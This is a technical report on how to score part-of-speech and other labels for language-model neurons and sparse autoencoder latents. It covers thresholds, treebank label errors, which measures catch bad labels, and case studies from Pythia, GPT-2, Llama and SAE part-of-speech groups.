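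Most random negative examples are easy to tell apart from the category. Researchers can find harder ones by looking for inputs that resemble the category but don't belong to it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of SAE latents, adds as many as 50 examples on which the described latent does not fire but a latent with a similar output direction does. For a passive-verb neuron, a researcher could add past participles in active verb phrases ("has written") and participles used as adjectives ("a broken window").

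Huang and colleagues built one set of examples for each kind of error. To find cases where a neuron fails to fire, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put each into a sentence. To find cases where it fires on text outside the description, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, then asked GPT-3.5 whether those strings fitted it. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

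This method has a good chance of revealing both kinds of error, however rare they are, but the scores no longer measure how the neuron behaves on ordinary text. In a list of 20 phrases, a rare word counts as much as a common one, so a neuron that fires only on the five most common members of a category would have a recall of 25% on the list, even if those five made up most of the category's occurrences in ordinary text.

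### What counts as firing

A neuron's precision and recall also depend on the threshold. These invented counts are for the same passive-verb neuron at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Fires on passive verbs | Fires on other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 8,910 | 10% | 99% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 600 | 150 | 80% | 60% | 0.69 |

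At a threshold of 0, a token with an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one with an activation of 5. Huang and colleagues use this threshold, which nobody can tune to make a neuron look better. Gurnee and colleagues take the cut-off from the trained probe. This shows more fairly how well the neuron could work as a classifier, but the result depends on how heavily the training weighted the positive examples.

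Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed top fraction of each neuron's activations, such as 0.5%, as firings. This makes neurons with different activation scales comparable, but it can lower the measured recall of a neuron that responds to a common category. In GUM, where about 11% of words are verbs, a neuron whose top 0.5% of activations are all on verbs would have a precision of 100% but a recall of at most 4.5%. A researcher could easily mistake it for a neuron that responds to only a few particular verbs.

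Reporting scores at several thresholds avoids relying on a single choice. For gated neurons, this should include thresholds for large negative activations.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a count treats all firings alike, though larger activations have a larger effect on the residual stream. Suppose the neuron's average activation is 3 on the 950 passive verbs and 0.8 on the 1,980 false alarms. Passive verbs then account for 32% of its firings but 64% of its activation summed over all firings. The share of firings is more useful for interpreting what a firing means, and the share of activation is more useful for understanding what the neuron mostly contributes to the model.

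Correlation uses the size of activations, while AUROC uses only their order. In tests on units with a known function, Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full activations did somewhat better than those based on counts. They suggest that thresholding discards useful information and that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every neuron.

Words split into several tokens also require a choice about how to combine the tokens' activations. Huang and colleagues take the highest activation over all the tokens in a string, so the neuron counts as firing if it fires on any of them. If a neuron fires at random on 2% of tokens outside its category, it will fire at least once in a three-token word about 6% of the time. Its false-positive rate will therefore be higher on rare words, which tokenizers split more often, even if its firing rate per token is the same for all words.

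### Errors and conventions in the labels

Even a perfect neuron would not match the labels perfectly, because some labels are wrong. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning, 2011) examines the errors in the Penn Treebank, an older collection that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles. The treebank's early documentation estimated that about 3% of its part-of-speech tags were wrong.

In an early experiment, two annotators who tagged the same text from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of the words. When they instead corrected the output of an automatic tagger, as the treebank's annotators did, they disagreed on 4.1%. Manning suspects some of this drop came from both annotators accepting the tagger's choice.

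Manning also examined 100 cases in which a more recent tagger disagreed with the treebank. The treebank's tag was clearly wrong in 15.5% of them. In another 28%, the guidelines did not specify a tag and the annotators had been inconsistent. In 12%, the right tag was unclear. More than half of the tagger's apparent errors were therefore at least partly due to the labels.

Annotators often mislabelled participles, which is a problem for anyone studying passive verbs. They often tagged a past participle as a past-tense verb when no auxiliary stood next to it. In "Our market got hit", they tagged "hit" as a base form. Participles before a noun can also be hard to distinguish from adjectives, and Manning considers "discontinued operations" unclear. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* (1997) found "requested" tagged as a participle in "the requested information"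 but "married" tagged as an adjective in "married women", although the two phrases have the same structure. A neuron that fires on both words will count as wrong on one of them.

For some words, the label is a matter of convention. The treebank tags "worth" as an adjective 65 times, as a noun 39 times and as a preposition 10 times. Some of the noun uses are clear, as in "the company's net worth", but in "worth the search" the word behaves partly like an adjective and partly like a preposition. The guidelines first recommended the preposition tag and later changed to an adjective phrase. Manning thinks annotators should agree on a tag for such words and accept that it reflects convenience more than linguistic fact. If a neuron's firing doesn't match the tag on one of these words, the mismatch is hardly an error.

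Label errors distort scores most for rare categories. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 true passive verbs among 100,000 tokens. Annotators miss 50 of these verbs and wrongly mark 99 (0.1%) of the other 99,000 tokens as passive. The neuron's measured precision is then 95%, its recall 91% and its F1 0.93. A neuron could score higher on these labels only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

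Wrong labels don't necessarily explain every mismatch, however. At an error rate of 3%, 100,000 tokens contain about 3,000 wrong tags, which is more than the 1,980 false alarms in the first example, but most of these wrong tags won't involve passive verbs. Reading a sample of the false alarms is the only way to find out how many are really passive verbs. This is especially important when the labels come from an automatic tagger. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (2024) collects sentences in which at least one of four standard taggers gets a particular word wrong, and many of the sentences are fairly straightforward.

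### Which measures detect a bad label

A label can be too narrow for a neuron or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "pet neuron" and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Its scores depend on which label we compare it with:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
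| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every picture on which the neuron fires shows an animal. Recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat", although the neuron also fires on pictures that each label leaves out. Only IoU is higher for the correct label, "pet", than for any other label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for measures. In the missing-labels test, they started with the correct label for a unit and removed it from a random half of the examples that had it, which made the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other examples until twice as many had it, which made it too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units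 in every test.

They ran the tests on 18 measures in eight settings. Six of these used image models and two used GPT-2, with text from the web. They also ran the tests on idealised neurons that match a label exactly, with labels covering anything from half of the examples to one in 10,000. These are the average shares of real units for which the score fell:

| Measure | Half of the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
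|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under a precision-recall curve. The area measure passed in the version that treats the description as the predictor. The version that ranks examples by activation was borderline, failing only when the label covered half of the examples. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages, and it became almost useless in one setting when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation.

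AUROC fails the missing-labels test because there are so many unlabelled tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens and 0 on the rest, and a label covers exactly 500 of those 1,000, half of the neuron's firings are outside the label and its precision is 50%. But those firings make up only 0.5% of the 99,500 unlabelled tokens, so a randomly chosen unlabelled token almost always has a lower activation than a labelled one. AUROC is 0.9975, compared with 1 for the correct label. For the incomplete label, F1 is 0.67, IoU is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.71.

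For the same reason, the difference of means, which Probeless uses to rank neurons, falls only from 1 to 0.995. A high Probeless rank is therefore weak evidence that a neuron fires only on the labelled category.

When a label is too broad or too narrow, the error is rarely random. For example, a neuron labelled "passive verb" might fire on all past participles. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real subclasses and superclasses of the objects in the images, the main measures had the same pass or fail results as before.

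The evidence from language models is narrower. The GPT-2 units were output units, each of which scores one token as the next word, and the labels were those same tokens. None was an MLP neuron with a grammatical label. But the argument about rare categories doesn't depend on the kind of unit, and most linguistic categories are rare enough for it to apply. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, since a measure could pass them and still be misleading in other ways.

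### Looking only at the strongest activations

A common way to check a label is to count how many of the examples with the highest activations fit it. This measures only precision, at a very high threshold. A label that is too broad will score well, and false alarms with lower activations will not appear.

Adding a few random examples can fail to expose a wrong description. A widely used score for descriptions of neurons compares predicted with actual activations on ten pieces of text, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong for every "2001", but if only one piece of text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that it appears in any of the five random ones is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. In tests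 by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation passed easily on the full data but failed on samples of this kind, where doubling the number of labels lowered the score for only 60% of units. They note that researchers can still favour strongly activating examples if they then weight the results to undo the bias.

Newer work on automatic descriptions still relies heavily on small, balanced samples. For each latent, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 examples that activate it and 50 random ones that do not, and reports AUROC. Here AUROC measures how well a description predicts firing, and this version of the score failed the extra-labels test. Harder negative examples reduce this weakness.

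*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model designed to have neurons that are easier to interpret. A language model describes each neuron from its top activations and then classifies ten active and ten silent examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with a similar loss. This is good evidence that the new model's neurons are easier to describe, but a neuron can still fire on far less than 87% of the text that seems to fit its description. If a neuron is active in 1% of examples and the classifier is right 87% of the time on both active and silent examples, the neuron fires in only about 6% of the examples that the classifier judges to fit.

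The way researchers prepare the examples can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored evaluations of 500 SAE latents from GPT-2. In each evaluation, a language model had judged whether the marked tokens in a short excerpt fitted the latent's description. In 91% of the excerpts that activated the latent, the middle token had the strongest activation. Chen tested a rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples, was 98%, compared with 84% for the language models.

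Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and under a more cautious assumption the rule's score drops to 88%. There was also little sign that the language models had used the shortcut. But if a rule that ignores the description can score this high, the score alone is poor evidence that the description is right. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found, in Chen's summary, that the choice of text and examples affects scores more than the choice of architecture. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach on the same examples without the description, and checking that the real score falls sharply when descriptions are shuffled between latents. The same check works for treebank labels, since a neuron's score for "passive verb" is more informative if we also know how other neurons score on the same tokens.

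## How often neurons fire outside their labels

Nobody has measured how often neurons fire outside their labels across a whole current model. Researchers would first need a label for every neuron, and many neurons may not fit any category that linguists use. Existing figures come from close studies of single neurons, or from samples that researchers chose because the neurons looked easy to explain. This selection should favour good matches, but most of these neurons still fire outside their labels or fail to fire on much of what their labels cover.

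### A passive-verb neuron and a verb neuron

Gurnee and colleagues found neuron 8915 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B (L8.N8915) by probing for passive verbs. It fires on all of them, so its recall is high. Its precision is low because it also fires on adpositions next to a passive verb, such as "by" in "chased by the cat", and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "a letter written by hand".

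Whether the extra participles are errors depends on how the annotators divided the verbs. "Written" has a passive meaning here and would be labeled Voice=Pass in GUM. Gurnee and colleagues list these participles separately from the passive verbs, so their passive label evidently left out at least some of them. This could greatly lower a neuron's measured precision. At most 52% of GUM's passive verbs have an auxiliary of their own, so a neuron that fired on every passive verb in GUM and nothing else would have 100% precision under GUM's label, but at most 52% if only verbs with an auxiliary counted as passive. The extra participles therefore look more like part of a reasonable category than like mistakes.

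The adpositions are harder to explain this way, because no part of speech includes both "chased" and "by". The neuron may respond to passive constructions and not only to passive verbs. Pythia processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "chased" in "the dog chased by the cat", the word could still be an ordinary past tense, as in "the dog chased a ball". The passive reading becomes likely only at "by". If this explanation is right, the neuron should not fire on "by" in "she stood by the door". The probe's score probably didn't count the adpositions, because the negative examples for grammatical features of verbs were other verbs.

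The second neuron, L9.N7566, came from probing for verbs in general and has high precision and low recall, the opposite of the first. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but misses passive verbs, verbs that modify a noun like an adjective ("a broken window"), plural verbs at the root of a sentence ("the dogs bark"), and past participles in some other positions. Most English verbs have the same form in the plural present as in the infinitive ("to bark"), so this neuron can't be responding to the form of the word alone.

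Gurnee and colleagues describe the two neurons as almost symmetrical. One fires on passive verbs and related participles, and the other on most other verbs but not on passives. Both separate two groups that the VERB tag puts together. This suggests that the model may generally divide verbs this way, but showing it would require a count over many more neurons.

### Neurons for compound words

High recall with low precision can mean that the label is too narrow, as it may be for the passive-verb neuron, or that the neuron is polysemantic. The scores look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to read the false alarms to see whether they have anything in common with the label.

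Neurons that detect compound words mostly don't fire outside their labels. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended in the pair, 4,000 that ended in the first word followed by a different one, and 4,000 that ended in the second word preceded by a different one. The probe had to identify the full pair from the activations on the last token. For every compound, many individual neurons were enough to do this almost perfectly.

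On a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in Pythia 70M, the smallest of the models, fires on "factors" in "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this neuron most strongly were the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" ("beauty"), so a researcher who looked only at those examples might have mistaken it for a German neuron.

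None of this could show up in the probe's test set, because every negative example contained one word of the pair. Suppose that "prime factors" occurs once in a million tokens, and that a neuron fires on every occurrence and on 0.1% of everything else. Its precision would be 99.6% on a test set that is 20% positive, like the one for compound words, but only 0.1% in running text, where there would be about a thousand false alarms for each hit.

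A model can still recognise a compound from such neurons by combining them. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. If each neuron fired on its own random 1% of other word pairs, only one pair in a million would make all three fire. For compound words, firing outside the label seems to be a normal part of how the model stores more word pairs than it has neurons.

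Gurnee and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with athletes. Probes for the sport that a named athlete plays identified neurons that seemed specific to, say, baseball players, but the test set contained only athletes' names. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons respond to anything about the sport. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which appears to respond to Canada.

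### A French neuron

In the same study, the neurons that best match their labels are those for a text's language or type. Gurnee and colleagues probed for nine languages in European Parliament records. They labeled each passage with its language and averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Because a neuron for French and a neuron for French nouns could have similar averages, they also recorded the activation on every token. One neuron fired on French text and almost nothing else.

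In text that isn't French, the French neuron fires on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. Some neurons for programming languages don't fire inside code comments, which are usually written in plain English. Both count as errors only because the label covers a whole passage or file. Someone labeling individual words might well mark a French politician's name in an English newspaper as French, and might not mark a comment in a Python file as Python.

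Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic, but stress that this is hard to prove. Someone would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. If a neuron also fired on an unrelated input that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Neurons with written descriptions

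Huang and colleagues tested a larger sample, 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL (2019). In an earlier project, GPT-4 had written short descriptions of about 300,000 of the model's neurons, and each description had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and they drew their sample at random from these.

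The neurons tested came from the 0.6% whose GPT-4 descriptions were best. In this report's terms, their average recall was 0.64 and their average precision was 0.50. On average, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the test strings that fitted its description, and half of the strings it did fire on were outside the description. The descriptions still did far better than chance, with a mean F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons.

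Huang and colleagues constructed the test sentences to reveal both kinds of error, so these are not rates for natural text. A different mix of sentences would have given a different precision.

The errors don't all belong to the neurons, either. GPT-4 wrote each description from a small number of examples, so a neuron could respond consistently to something that GPT-4 described badly. The individual cases suggest a mixture:

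| Description | Fires in | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |
| "Most" and words of comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| Colour words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |

The first neuron also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia, and the second in one about a doorknob, though neither sentence has an obvious connection to the neuron's description. The third neuron fired in a sentence where "most" modifies a noun, but not in one where it modifies an adjective. If this pattern held across more sentences, a part-of-speech label would describe the neuron better than GPT-4's wording does, but two sentences are too few to establish that. Many of the other descriptions, such as years or words about Linux and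 robots, have little to do with grammar, so the averages are weak evidence about grammatical categories in particular.

Among the 300 neurons, the scores from GPT-4 also didn't help identify the accurate descriptions. The correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. However, all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation.

### Neurons that fire on most tokens

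Firing rates on ordinary text are available for a few neurons. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) analysed the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Seven of the block's 3,072 neurons fire on more than 75% of tokens, and Balogh links each of them to a different linguistic property. One fires especially often on currencies, dates and names, and especially rarely on abstract adjectives.

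A neuron that fires this often can't have high precision for any ordinary category. If verbs are 11% of words, as in GUM, a neuron that fires on 75% of words has a precision of at most 15% for verbs, even if it fires on every verb. Balogh chose the seven neurons partly because their most and least favoured classes of token differed more than tenfold. If this compares firing rates, each neuron fires on less than 10% of the tokens in its least favoured class. In that case, labelling the tokens a neuron doesn't fire on would be more informative than labelling those it does.

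The threshold accounts for part of the high rates. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its activation is more than 0.1 from zero in either direction. GELU gives values down to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, so this rule includes some tokens on which the neuron would normally count as off. Another neuron in the same block fires on 70.9% of tokens by this rule but on 11.3% with a threshold of 1. Its activations form two groups, one around 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, and the lower threshold counts both. The seven neurons are extreme cases by design, and the model is old and small, so these rates can't be used to estimate those of other neurons.

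### Separate ranges of activation

Precision and recall at a threshold treat higher activations as stronger evidence for the label, which could make a neuron look less informative than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1 on verbs, 3 on nouns and 0 on everything else. Any threshold that catches the verbs also catches the nouns, but activations between 0.5 and 2 occur only on verbs.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose labelling neurons this way, with a different range for each concept. They use "neuron" to mean one dimension of a layer's output, and their concepts are properties of whole texts, such as a news story's topic or a message's emotion. Their results may therefore not carry over to MLP neurons and grammatical concepts. They tested BERT and GPT-2 after training each on the classification task, and Llama 3.2 3B without such training.

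For a single concept, the activations of most neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between the curves for different concepts as minimal, and an appendix gives figures for every pair of concepts, calculated from AUROC. These are the shares of pairs with little and with a lot of overlap:

| Model and concepts | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|
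| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT, news topics | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| BERT, emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, news topics | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama, news topics | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama, emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

"Minimal" describes the overlap in BERT on encyclopedia topics, but not in Llama. For emotions in Llama, pairs that overlap almost completely are nine times as common as pairs that hardly overlap. BERT's good results are also less surprising than they look, because it was trained to separate exactly these classes and Haider and colleagues mostly examined the second-to-last layer. In GPT-2, the curves for different classes overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

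The ranges are wide. Each one extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the concept's average, which covers about 99% of a bell curve. If two concepts have averages two standard deviations apart, 69% of the second concept's activations fall inside the first one's range, even though the AUROC is high, at 0.92. The averages would have to be five standard deviations apart for the two ranges not to overlap at all.

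Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fully separate the concepts. In Llama, setting activations to zero only inside a news topic's range lowered accuracy on the other topics by 48 points, compared with 66 points when they zeroed the same neurons completely. Ranges still seem worth testing on grammatical labels, because measures based on a single threshold would miss a neuron whose activations for verbs fall in the middle of its range.

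### Attribution in Llama 3.1

The most detailed recent tables come from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and a reader could easily mistake them for firing rates. For each neuron, the tables give an AUROC, an "in-class" percentage and an "out-of-class" percentage. All three are based on attribution, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the model's output on a particular prompt:

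$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the total score the model gives to its five most likely next tokens. The derivative, computed on a simplified version of the model, measures how much $m$ would change if the activation changed slightly. If a neuron has the same activation of 3 on two prompts, but the derivative is 0.2 on the first and 0 on the second, its attribution is 0.6 on the first and 0 on the second.

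Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They also asked it for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. These are some of the neurons they report:

| Label | Neuron | AUROC | In-class | Out-of-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ends in 1 | L21/N10677 | 0.999 | 2.40% | 0.04% |
| Sum ends in 7 | L28/N10436 | 0.990 | 1.70% | 0.00% |
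| Tens digit of the sum is 9 | L28/N6838 | 0.851 | 2.36% | 1.40% |
| Prompt is in Hindi | L31/N742 | 1.000 | 24.13% | 0.00% |
| Question is about size | L14/N2801 | 1.000 | 1.05% | 0.00% |

The percentages appear to be average attributions as a share of the total output score, not firing rates, since some entries in the full tables are negative. A neuron with an out-of-class value of 0.00% may therefore still have fired outside its class. Its firing may not have affected the answer, or its contribution may have been too small to count, because Arora and colleagues dropped neurons that contributed less than 0.5% on a prompt.

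They also selected these neurons for their extreme AUROCs, so the values don't describe typical neurons. The opposites test had only 54 prompts, six in each language. Even with so few prompts, any one neuron is very unlikely to reach an AUROC of 1 by luck. But the prompts all ask the same kind of question, so the AUROC doesn't measure how the neuron behaves in other Hindi text.

The neurons came with descriptions that another language model had written from their activations on general text. These descriptions often don't mention the role found in the test. The neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years in discussions of US presidents. In both example years, 2017 and 1797, the marked tokens are the digits just before the final 7. This fits a neuron that helps the model predict a 7, whether in a sum or in a date. The label "sum ends in 7" would then be accurate for the addition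 problems but far too narrow for other text.

Arora and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". They examined the strongest activations of several neurons that contributed to this choice. One neuron, L17/N4140, fires on plural nouns in several languages, but its strongest activations also include the Russian "sinimi", a plural form of the adjective for "deep blue". "Plural words" might therefore be a better label than "plural nouns". The neuron's precision and recall for either label are unknown because they looked only at the strongest activations.

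Some of the other neurons have different labels for positive and negative activations, which is possible because Llama's neurons are gated. L19/N12056 has large negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they". It also has large positive activations, though less consistently, on plural forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, so a positive threshold alone would miss the English subjects.

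## Part-of-speech labels on sparse autoencoder latents

Neurons may match grammatical labels poorly because several features share each neuron. If so, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should match better, because researchers designed SAEs to separate those features. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing one model's neurons and latents on the same treebank labels. It is also unclear whether latents start with an advantage, because Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Good data exist on latents alone, and they show how hard it is to decide what counts as a match.

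### From latents to groups

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tests all 17 Universal Dependencies tags on Llama-3-8B (2024) with the GUM treebank. The SAE has 131,072 latents and reconstructs the residual stream after layer 30, close to the model's output. It is a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

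When a word had several tokens, they used the activations on the first one. This can attach the word's label to a misleading token, such as "Any" when a tokenizer splits "Anyhow".

For each tag, they trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to separate the tag's words from all others. Even with the penalty, the noun probe gave nonzero weights to 10,043 latents, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions to 645. They then ranked the latents with positive weights and went down the list until the chosen latents covered 95% of the tag's words in the training data:

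$$\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{\text{words with the tag on which at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires}}{\text{all words with the tag}}$$

A latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. The latents chosen for a tag form its group. The noun group has 34 latents, the verb group 52, the determiner group 11 and the coordinating conjunction group 4. The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, and 12% of these belong to more than one group.

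Bondielli and colleagues warn against concluding from these group sizes that the model has a more compact concept of a conjunction than of a verb. English has so few conjunctions that a handful of latents, each responding to one word, could cover them without any general concept. In line with this explanation, every closed class has a smaller group than every open class (at most 28 latents, compared with at least 34). But the number of different words in a class can't be the whole explanation, because the interjection group has 38 latents, more than the noun group.

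Coverage also doesn't account for false positives, where a latent fires on words without the tag. A latent that fired on every word would cover any tag by itself, so a small group that covers a tag may contain a few precise latents or a few that fire on nearly every word.

### What the probes recover

Bondielli and colleagues also trained probes to choose among all 17 tags. Macro F1 is the average of the tags' F1 scores, with rare tags counting as much as common ones:

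| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, with a random tag for each distinct word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Activations at layer 30, without the SAE | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings at the model's input | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The random tags are a control task, and the 34-point gap in accuracy shows that the probe does more than memorise which word has which tag. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, but the last row of the table makes this doubtful. A word's input embedding is the same wherever the word appears, so a probe trained on embeddings can't distinguish "a drink" from "they drink", yet it does exactly as well as the probe trained on latents. Similar words have similar embeddings, so the embedding probe can generalise from one noun to another without using the context.

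The score of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that the latents represent the part of speech a word has in its sentence. The activations at layer 30 seem to contain more of that information, because a probe does better on them than on the latents.

The 498 latents in the groups carry most of the part-of-speech information found in the latents. A probe restricted to them had a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of them with random latents, accuracy fell to 0.69, and with 498 random latents it was 0.24. Answering "noun" every time would score about 0.17. In BERT, by contrast, probes restricted to random sets of neurons were surprisingly accurate. The difference is probably due to sparsity, since most latents are inactive on any given word and a random set of them often gives the probe no useful information.

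### How many groups fire on a word

Bondielli and colleagues built the groups to fire on 95% of their own tag's words in the training data. On the held-out part of GUM, most groups still fired on more than 95%. This shows that the groups generalise to new text, but not that they are specific to their tags.

To measure that, they calculated how often each group fires on the words of every other tag. Write $M_{c,c'}$ for the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires. The distinctiveness of a tag is then

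$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The average distinctiveness over the 17 tags is 0.27. If every group fired equally often on a tag's words, the tag's distinctiveness would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

The denominator of the distinctiveness formula sums over all groups for words with tag $c$, so it gives the average number of groups that fire on such a word. For nouns, $M_{c,c}$ is 0.949 and the distinctiveness is 0.336, so an average of 0.949/0.336, or about 2.8, groups fire on a noun, including the noun group. A distinctiveness of 1 would mean that no other group fires on the tag's words. Bondielli and colleagues instead explain it as meaning that the group fires only on its own tag's words.

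An invented case with two tags shows how far this can be from precision. Suppose that the noun group fires on every word and the verb group fires on all verbs and nothing else:

| | Noun group fires | Verb group fires | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Verbs | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

Nouns get a perfect score even though their group also fires on every verb, while verbs get a poor score even though their group is perfect. To find a group's precision, we would have to add up its firings over all tags, weighting each tag by how common it is.

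The distinctiveness scores are still useful as counts of groups:

| Tag | Latents in the group | Recall | Distinctiveness | Groups that fire per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 34 | 0.949 | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| VERB | 52 | 0.952 | 0.303 | 3.1 |
| DET (determiner) | 11 | 0.977 | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) | 17 | 0.976 | 0.224 | 4.4 |
| INTJ (interjection) | 38 | 0.924 | 0.093 | 9.9 |

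An interjection activates about ten of the 17 groups. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the annotation, because the interjection tag covers words as different as "like", "well" and "God". The verb and noun groups also overlap on pairs like "to drink" and "the drink", where a latent may blend two senses of one word.

Subordinating conjunctions overlap with prepositions because words like "after" can be either, as in "after we ate" and "after lunch". Llama processes text from left to right, so at "after" it has little information about which label is correct.

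Bondielli and colleagues also tested the groups on simple sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "There is a dog", "I see the dog" and "I walk". They counted a group firing on a word as a prediction of that group's tag. Average recall was 0.94, but precision was only 0.19. Each word has one correct tag, so about five groups fired per word (0.94/0.19).

Part of the problem is that some latents fire on the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of a sentence, the latents that had fired on "I" moved to the "1". Sentences like "I walk" activate about 12 groups on average. Adding an adverb raises the total to about 17, and a full stop to about 20. Each extra token adds four or five groups, which would leave seven or eight for the first token, "I". Precision should therefore be higher in longer sentences. The same latents may also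 explain some of the ten groups that fire on interjections, since words like "well" often come first.

Average distinctiveness also varied by layer, at 0.15 in layer 2, 0.32 in layer 15 and 0.27 in layer 30. With recall near 95%, roughly six groups fired per word at layer 2 and three at layer 15, although Bondielli and colleagues call the averages stable.

### Groups and single latents

These figures all describe groups of latents, not single latents. A group counts as firing if any of its members fires, so it can fire on many words outside its tag even when each member rarely does. Suppose the 34 latents in the noun group fire independently, each on 3% of the words that are not nouns. The chance that none of them fires on such a word is $0.97^{34}$, or about 36%, so the group fires on about 64% of these words.

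Recall grows in the same way. If each latent also fires on 8.4% of nouns, the group fires on 95% of them. About one word in six in GUM is a noun, which gives these scores:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 8% | 3% | 36% |
| Group of 34 | 95% | 64% | 23% |

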